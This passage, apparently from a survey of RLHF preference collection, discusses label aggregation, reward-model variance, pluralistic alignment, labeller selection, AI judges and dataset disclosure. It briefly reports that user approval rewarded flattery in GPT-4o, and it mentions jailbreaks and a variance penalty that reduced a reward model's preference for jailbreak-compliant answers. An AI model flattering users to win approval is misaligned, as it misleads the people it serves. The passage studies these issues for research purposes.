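Majority voting is expensive for training data. A label that matches a researcher's choice 77% of the time carries about 1.5 times as much information about that choice as one that matches 72% of the time, but it costs three times as much. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Several votes make more sense for a test set, where a wrong label distorts the measurement of every model the developer tests.

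Removing disputed pairs is no better supported. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset that more than one person had labelled. The votes ranged from unanimous, such as 22 to 0, to evenly split, such as 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of levels and a random sample.

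The mixture produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so unanimous pairs may teach a model only superficial differences. They tested one task with fairly small training sets. But Stiennon and colleagues had also found that removing less confident labels made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't help.

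### Soft labels and predicted distributions

A soft label records the share of people who chose each response. If 60% chose A, the reward model is trained to predict a 60% chance that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This keeps more information than a majority label, but an even split always produces a target gap of zero, whether everyone thought the responses were equally good or half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B.

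Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
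| One score, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average score and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on every label instead of the majority did not help. Predicting a variance as well as an average helped detect some disputes without reducing accuracy, but with a score of 0.615, the method is still far from reliable. A developer could use it to choose which pairs to send to more labellers, but not to determine what people think.

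Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues asked an AI judge about MultiPref pairs, it named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). They also found six unclear requests in an existing test of chatbots where one model had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five. A developer who relies on such a judge may penalise a model for handling disagreement sensibly.

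When a model predicts a distribution of opinions for each response, comparisons alone can't determine how widely those opinions vary in absolute terms. Suppose opinions of response A average 1 and opinions of response B average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two opinions vary independently, A wins about 76% of the time. Doubling both averages and both standard deviations gives the same 76%.

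Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra labels per response fix this. One records whether the response passes a low standard and the other whether it passes a high one. If 84% of people think a response passes a standard set at 0 and 50% think it passes one set at 1, then its average score is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. They report better reward models on four datasets, but the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges. The method would be worth testing with people, since asking them whether a response is acceptable is useful anyway.

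A developer still has to decide what to do with the variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of choices about helpfulness and choices about avoiding harm, then penalised responses whose scores varied widely. This made the reward model less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Penalising variance could also lower the score of a good answer that a minority dislikes.

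### Separate models and the worst-off group

If two groups prefer different responses and the model's input shows which group a user belongs to, the model can give each group the response it prefers. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the same response, or the same mixture of the two, yields an average utility of 0.5, while choosing by group yields 1.

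But most people belong to several groups. Ten overlapping groups produce up to 1,024 combinations, and training a separate model for each would leave very little data for most of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by training one model that takes a person's groups into account. They prove that it can reach the limit found by Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, and the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups still need more data in total, because few of the people sampled belong to them.

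A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which means that group got about 93% of the welfare its best single choice would have given, rather than 78%. The result is encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, and the method requires each person's group memberships during both training and use.

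Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to do without this information. Their method represents each comparison as the difference between the chosen and rejected options, then finds the main directions along which these differences vary. A new user makes a few comparisons, which determine how much weight each direction gets in that user's reward model. The method predicted simulated users' preferences well in driving and robot tasks, but the researchers didn't test it on text.

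When everyone must get the same response, a developer can choose the one that is best for the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. In the example with three answer lengths, suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a third choice 0. The worst-off group gets 0 from A or C and 0.5 from B, so this rule picks B. It would still pick B if only 1% of people wanted more detail, although the average score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.51. Protecting that 1% makes sense if a bad answer would seriously harm them, but much less if they would just find it a little short. The rule is also risky if the group consists of labellers who share a misunderstanding.

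### The case for a single score

A single score is simple, takes little computation, and works well by the usual tests. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* used only ordinary Bradley–Terry training on 26 million carefully selected comparisons, and the best of them led all the open reward models tested on seven benchmarks. The paper also reports that changing the training loss brought no consistent improvement among variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter model. Improving the data seems to have helped more than representing preferences in more complicated ways.

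A reward model trained on some labellers' choices can also learn a lot that applies to other labellers, at least when they come from the same pool and follow the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

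This evidence is limited because benchmarks usually mark one response as correct, so a model can't score higher by accounting for differences in what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on pooled labels already applies a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it deliberately. It also describes some alternatives, including MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning, as not yet settled practice.

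A single score is a sensible default for facts, code and other matters on which careful labellers would agree. To find where a single score fails, a developer can have five people compare the same few hundred pairs and keep each person's choices. If they disagree because of errors, better checking will help more than a new way of combining their choices. If they disagree because a request is unclear, the model can ask what the user meant, and if they want different lengths or formats, it can follow the user's stated preference. Disagreements about when to refuse need a written policy, because averaging the labellers' choices would only hide the decision.

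## Deciding whose preferences to collect

People who are never asked for their preferences have no say in the result, no matter how a developer combines its labellers' choices. In the early work, the groups asked were small. Stiennon and colleagues surveyed the labellers who compared their summaries, and 21 replied. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT and got 19 replies from about 40 labellers.

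| | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Younger labellers | 67% aged 20 to 39 | 74% aged 18 to 34 |
| Oldest labellers | None aged 60 or over | None aged 65 or over |
| University degree | 85% | 89% |

The surveys were so small that one person accounts for about 5%, so the figures are rough. Still, both groups were young and highly educated, and the mix of nationalities changed a lot in two years, even though OpenAI hired partly through the same firms both times. Nobody seems to have chosen either mix deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues write that they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

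### How the developer's own preferences get in

OpenAI kept the labellers who agreed with its researchers. Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers paid training, in which some comparisons came with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They dropped labellers who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often. For InstructGPT, candidates for the labelling job ranked responses and flagged sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task.

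A test like this can change the balance of tastes among the people who pass. Suppose half the candidates like short answers, as the researchers do, and agree with the researchers on 80% of comparisons, while the other half like detail and agree on 60%. If candidates must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons to pass, about 80% of those who like short answers will pass, but only 13% of those who like detail. About 86% of the people hired will then share the researchers' taste.

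Labellers' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could choose one response in training and the other in testing without changing their mind. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and asked labellers to give more weight to those near the top.

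Even the prompts reflected OpenAI's own network, because the customers who wrote them came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Some customers may also have wanted things their users did not, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for longer.

### What labellers are for

Whether any of this is a fault depends on why the developer hired labellers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles labellers can have. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

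| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as it would | Which response best fits company policy? | It can overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this claim true? | It should reconsider |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | It should accept the finding, but need not act on it |
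| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | It should comply |

OpenAI's screening makes sense if labellers are there to apply OpenAI's policy, but it would bias a sample of public opinion by removing people whose views differ from the researchers'. A high agreement rate is a good sign only when labellers are applying the developer's policy or judging a matter of fact, because labellers who represent a divided public should disagree.

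Giving labellers authority requires the most from a developer. Coyne argues that a single labeller has no authority, and that a representative group has it only if the developer agrees to be bound by the group's answers. One objection is that labellers can't have authority over the company that wrote their questions and pays them. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies and then let them operate independently. A company could do the same, but if it can quietly ignore the panel's answers, the panel has no more authority than an opinion poll.

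### Six places to get preferences

Developers have more options than hiring contractors, and each leaves somebody out.

| Source | Whose views enter | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract labellers | People who accept the pay and pass the developer's tests | People who don't do this work or fail the tests because they disagree |
| Subject experts | People with recognised knowledge | People who live with the consequences but lack the credentials |
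| A sample of the public | People who match the population on the traits the developer measures | Other countries and languages, and viewpoints that no quota tracks |
| A product's users | People who use the product and bother to vote | Non-users, people who gave up on it, and others whom its answers affect |
| The developer's written rules | The staff who write them and anyone they consult | Everyone they do not consult |
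| AI judges | The people behind the judge's training data, and whoever writes its instructions | Anyone missing from that data, which few outsiders can inspect |

### PRISM

The best-known attempt to widen the pool is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, and most went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two about the person's values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on.

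Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing a number, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though participants in the dataset as a whole are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

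The ranking of the models depended on whose preferences the researchers counted. One model fell four places when they counted only people in the United States, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so some of these changes are probably noise. The ranking also depended on the topic. One small model did well on controversial topics but badly in ordinary conversations.

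PRISM can't show how much of this comes from people wanting different things, because no two participants judged the same conversation. If a model does worse with Americans, they may have different tastes, may have asked it harder questions, or may have received worse answers. Kirk and colleagues looked for near-identical prompts to reduce this problem. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. Differences in ratings persisted within such groups, but the people in them were still rating different answers.

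The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. The models chosen by 100 white people suited the population slightly better on average than a representative group's choices, but suited everyone who was not white less well.

No model was the favourite of most people who saw it. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw, well above the 25% expected from random choice.

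### The same word for different wishes

PRISM's survey also asked people to write a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts these instructions by the values they mention. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. People wrote what came to mind, so leaving out a value doesn't mean they reject it. When asked directly about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, they rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average.

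The disagreements about meaning are a bigger problem. Some people wanted facts backed by expert consensus, some wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others suppressed. A reward model trained on all their choices would have to average these preferences. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% did not. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

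Many people also gave conditional instructions, such as to avoid aggressive language unless the user asks for it. Comparisons can capture a condition like this only if the dataset includes prompts both with and without the request.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same items

Testing whether the choice of annotators matters requires two pools of annotators to judge the same responses. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this dataset to test how much it matters which pool is hired.

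The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, so a pool's "majority" often depends on how the researcher resolves such splits. Jha avoided this problem by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On those pairs, the pools still gave different answers 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In MT-Bench, another test of chatbots, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. In both datasets, the two pools still ranked the six models in the same order.

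The 9.2% is weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowd workers than it seems. Suppose the two pools have identical preferences, and each person picks the usual favourite with probability p. Ignoring ties, two pairs of people who each agree among themselves will still choose opposite winners this often:

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)²

At p = 82%, this is about 9%. Ordinary variation between people could therefore account for the whole figure. A better test would be whether an expert and a crowd worker disagree more often than two crowd workers do, but Jha does not report this.

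The models' win rates are better evidence. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points. Experts and crowd workers therefore probably differ in their preferences, but not by much on average.

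### Why six models are too few

The ranking could stay the same because the pools barely differ or because the models were far apart. Two models swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimated how likely at least one swap is if more models share the same range of win rates:

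| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that changing the pool moves at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The calculation assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent. A swap in rank between models one point apart matters little to someone choosing a chatbot, though it may matter a lot to companies that advertise their rank.

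Differences between crowd workers and experts can affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models don't reduce the labels to one average per model. Suppose crowd workers favour friendly answers about medicine and experts favour precise ones, while for poems it is the other way round. The differences could cancel out in a ranking, but a reward model trained on the crowd workers' labels would still wrongly learn to favour friendly answers about medicine over precise ones. Jha trained no reward models, so this is a conjecture. Reversing 10% of labels at random did little damage in Wu's experiment, so the risk depends on whether the two groups differ consistently on particular kinds of prompt.

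### Why AI judges might side with the crowd

Jha also had three open models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. On pairs where a judge gave the same answer whichever response came first, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three judges. Across all pairs, the differences shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could be due to chance. An earlier run of one judge on half as many pairs found no clear difference.

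Nobody knows the reason. Jha first thought that noisy labels were hiding a larger effect, in which case the most consistent judge should have shown the largest effect. It showed the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possible explanation is that developers trained these judges on crowd workers' choices, which would mean that one pool's taste was passing into the next model's training data. There is no public record of the judges' data to check this against.

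How the researcher runs the judge matters more than this lean. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' choices on 24 to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the answer format for one judge, the judge's choices matched its earlier ones 47% of the time. A researcher who claims that an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans, and how the judge was asked.

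### Changing the pool and retraining

The most direct way to test whether it matters whose preferences are collected is to train the same model on different people's choices. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans, and found that models trained on different social groups behaved differently. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) asked whether a more representative group produces a better model.

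Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. Sana and colleagues set quotas from the American adult population on seven traits, including age, education and religion. A program then designed a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM participants that met the quotas, making the smallest chance of selection as large as possible. The researchers trained one model on the choices of a single panel drawn from this lottery. They trained another on everyone's choices, weighted by each person's chance of selection:

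loss = Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is person i's chance of being on the panel and Lᵢ is the average training loss over that person's comparisons. Someone who made 100 comparisons therefore counts no more than someone with the same πᵢ who made ten.

The yardstick was a set of 75 principles from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for an AI and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

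| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Panel of 145 against all 1,394 participants, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Panel of 145 against PRISM's American sample of 230 | 57.6% |
| All participants weighted against all participants unweighted | 52.0% |

Better representation may explain only a little of the panel's impressive win rate. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, the panel's loss equals the weighted loss exactly. If better representation were the main cause, weighting should have helped about as much as the panel did. But weighting gained only two points over an even split, and part of that gain may come from counting each person equally, regardless of how many comparisons they made, which the unweighted version did not do.

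The other ten points or so could be due to chance, since Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel. They could also come from repetition. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each of the panel's 5,737 pairs was used about 20 times, and each pair in the full dataset only twice. When the researchers shortened the panel's training so that the model's weights changed by a comparable amount, the models ranked in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps. That makes repetition a less likely explanation, but training on several panels would be a better test.

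The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American study and 27 came from the British one. A Briton who matches an American in age, education and religion may still have different politics. The results are good evidence that changing the pool changes the model, but not that demographic quotas are what improves it.

### Users as labellers

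Users know what they meant by a prompt, and often know the subject better than a contractor does. They also supply comparisons for free when a chatbot shows them two answers. But *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that nobody checks users' work, and that some will click on either answer to get rid of the question.

They suggest taking the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability p, a given user chooses it with probability

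1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If p averages 70%, someone who clicks at random will choose the stronger model half the time and a careful user 70% of the time. The developer can estimate η from a user's history and drop the votes of careless users.

This could also remove people with unusual tastes. A careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style will look just like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that p has the same average for every user, and they suggest grouping users when the averages differ. The method also needs many votes from each user. Even 20 votes leave a margin of error of about 22 points, and an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user.

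Votes can still be useful in bulk. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used votes on AI-built websites from Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The test set excluded ties and included only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites. A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes predicted 68.2% of the test votes from the code alone, and 70.2% when it also had a recording of an AI agent using each site. General-purpose AI judges reached 69.1% at best.

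These votes show what Arena's visitors like, which may not be what other people like. When Kirk and colleagues ranked models by the same method on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT models did much worse on PRISM. But the prompts differed as well as the people. Arena users ask more about code, and PRISM participants ask more about values. Users' approval can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

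### Written rules and AI judges

A developer can also write down what it wants and have an AI model apply it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses using a list of principles. Such principles are easier to inspect than thousands of individual choices, but someone still has to decide what they say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that one of Anthropic's principles was to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The model's judgement then depends on a guess about what billions of people would find offensive.

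The 75 principles in Sana and colleagues' test came from Collective Constitutional AI, an attempt to let the public write such rules. Its participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. In 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote that the project was the only step they could find towards a participatory version of Constitutional AI, and that it included only Americans. Such a project can give the public a say in the wording, but someone still has to decide which statements to merge, how to train on them and whether to release the resulting model.

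AI judges can extend a few people's views to a very large dataset. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI models working from human-labelled examples helped produce about a million preference pairs. A later stage sorted tens of millions more without human labelling, often by keeping a pair's existing label if the current reward model gave that label high confidence. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so it would be very hard to work out whose preferences the final 26 million reflect.

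### Whose preferences should count?

Better sampling can't determine whose preferences a developer should collect. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that their researchers, labellers or customers were the right source of preferences.

One option is to give equal weight to everyone the model affects. People then don't have to prove moral expertise to have a say in a system that will influence their lives, and a company cannot easily stack a random sample in its favour. The strongest objection is that some answers are not real preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. If someone has never thought about how an AI should discuss abortion, giving their click equal weight does not represent them. This is a better reason to give people time and information before asking them than to leave them out. Equal weighting can also be unfair when some people have more at stake. Ouyang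 and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

Others would rely on informed people. This is plainly right for the toddler's dose of paracetamol, where one pharmacist's judgment would be better than a thousand parents' votes. But a pharmacist can know the dose without knowing how much risk a parent should accept, or whether a worried parent needs comfort before numbers. Experts also disagree with each other, as MultiPref's did on half of all pairs. And the developer usually decides who counts as an expert, so its own views can still affect the results through whom it hires.

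If people want different things, perhaps each should get a model that suits them. The lack of a majority favourite in PRISM supports this, and personalisation would avoid imposing one group's taste on another. It works well for length, tone and format, but badly when a user wants something harmful, or when the harm falls on somebody else, such as the target of a harassing message. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that act human. A common compromise lets users adjust a model within limits, but doesn't settle who should set those limits.

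The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. People who disagree about individual answers might agree that a model should not deceive them. They can also debate a public principle, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. But people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. Half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness, but they would not all accept the same answer to a disputed question. Whoever applies the principle, whether a labeller or an AI judge, will make many of the decisions it was supposed to settle.

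These positions conflict less if different people decide different things, which is Coyne's main recommendation. For the paracetamol question, pharmacists can check the dose and the parent can choose how much detail to get. Whether a chatbot should give doses for toddlers at all affects people who will never use it, so there is a case for asking a representative group. This requires separate questions for accuracy, style and acceptability. It doesn't remove the dispute, because someone still has to decide which category an issue belongs to. For example, whether a joke is offensive could be a matter of personal taste or of public policy.

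### What a dataset should disclose

A developer that can't justify its choice of labellers to everyone can at least disclose it. Jha tried to repeat the comparison of pools on two other datasets but couldn't, because no two people in PRISM judged the same items, and the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contained only combined scores, with no record of who gave them. Both problems are easy to avoid during collection but impossible to fix afterwards if the developer has discarded the records.

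| What to disclose | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| How the developer recruited, paid and screened labellers, and how many failed | Whether screening removed people for having different tastes |
| Every label with an anonymous labeller number, before any combining | Whether a few people supplied most of the data, and where people disagree |
| A shared set of comparisons that people from every pool judged | Whether the pools want different things |
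| The full instructions, with the date of each change | Which preferences came from the developer |
| Where the prompts and responses came from | Whose needs the data cover |
| Which labels came from an AI model, with its name, instructions, answer format and response order | Whether the label would survive a different setup |
| What the developer filtered out or gave extra weight, and why | Whether it discarded a minority view as noise |

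Labellers' backgrounds are the hardest item to publish. Researchers need them to test whether a model suits one group better than another, but a labeller's age, religion, job and country, linked to their conversations about abortion or their family, could identify them. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, replaced identities with codes, checked for personal information and banned attempts to identify people. A more cautious developer could publish only totals for the whole pool and let outside researchers analyse the linked records without taking a copy.
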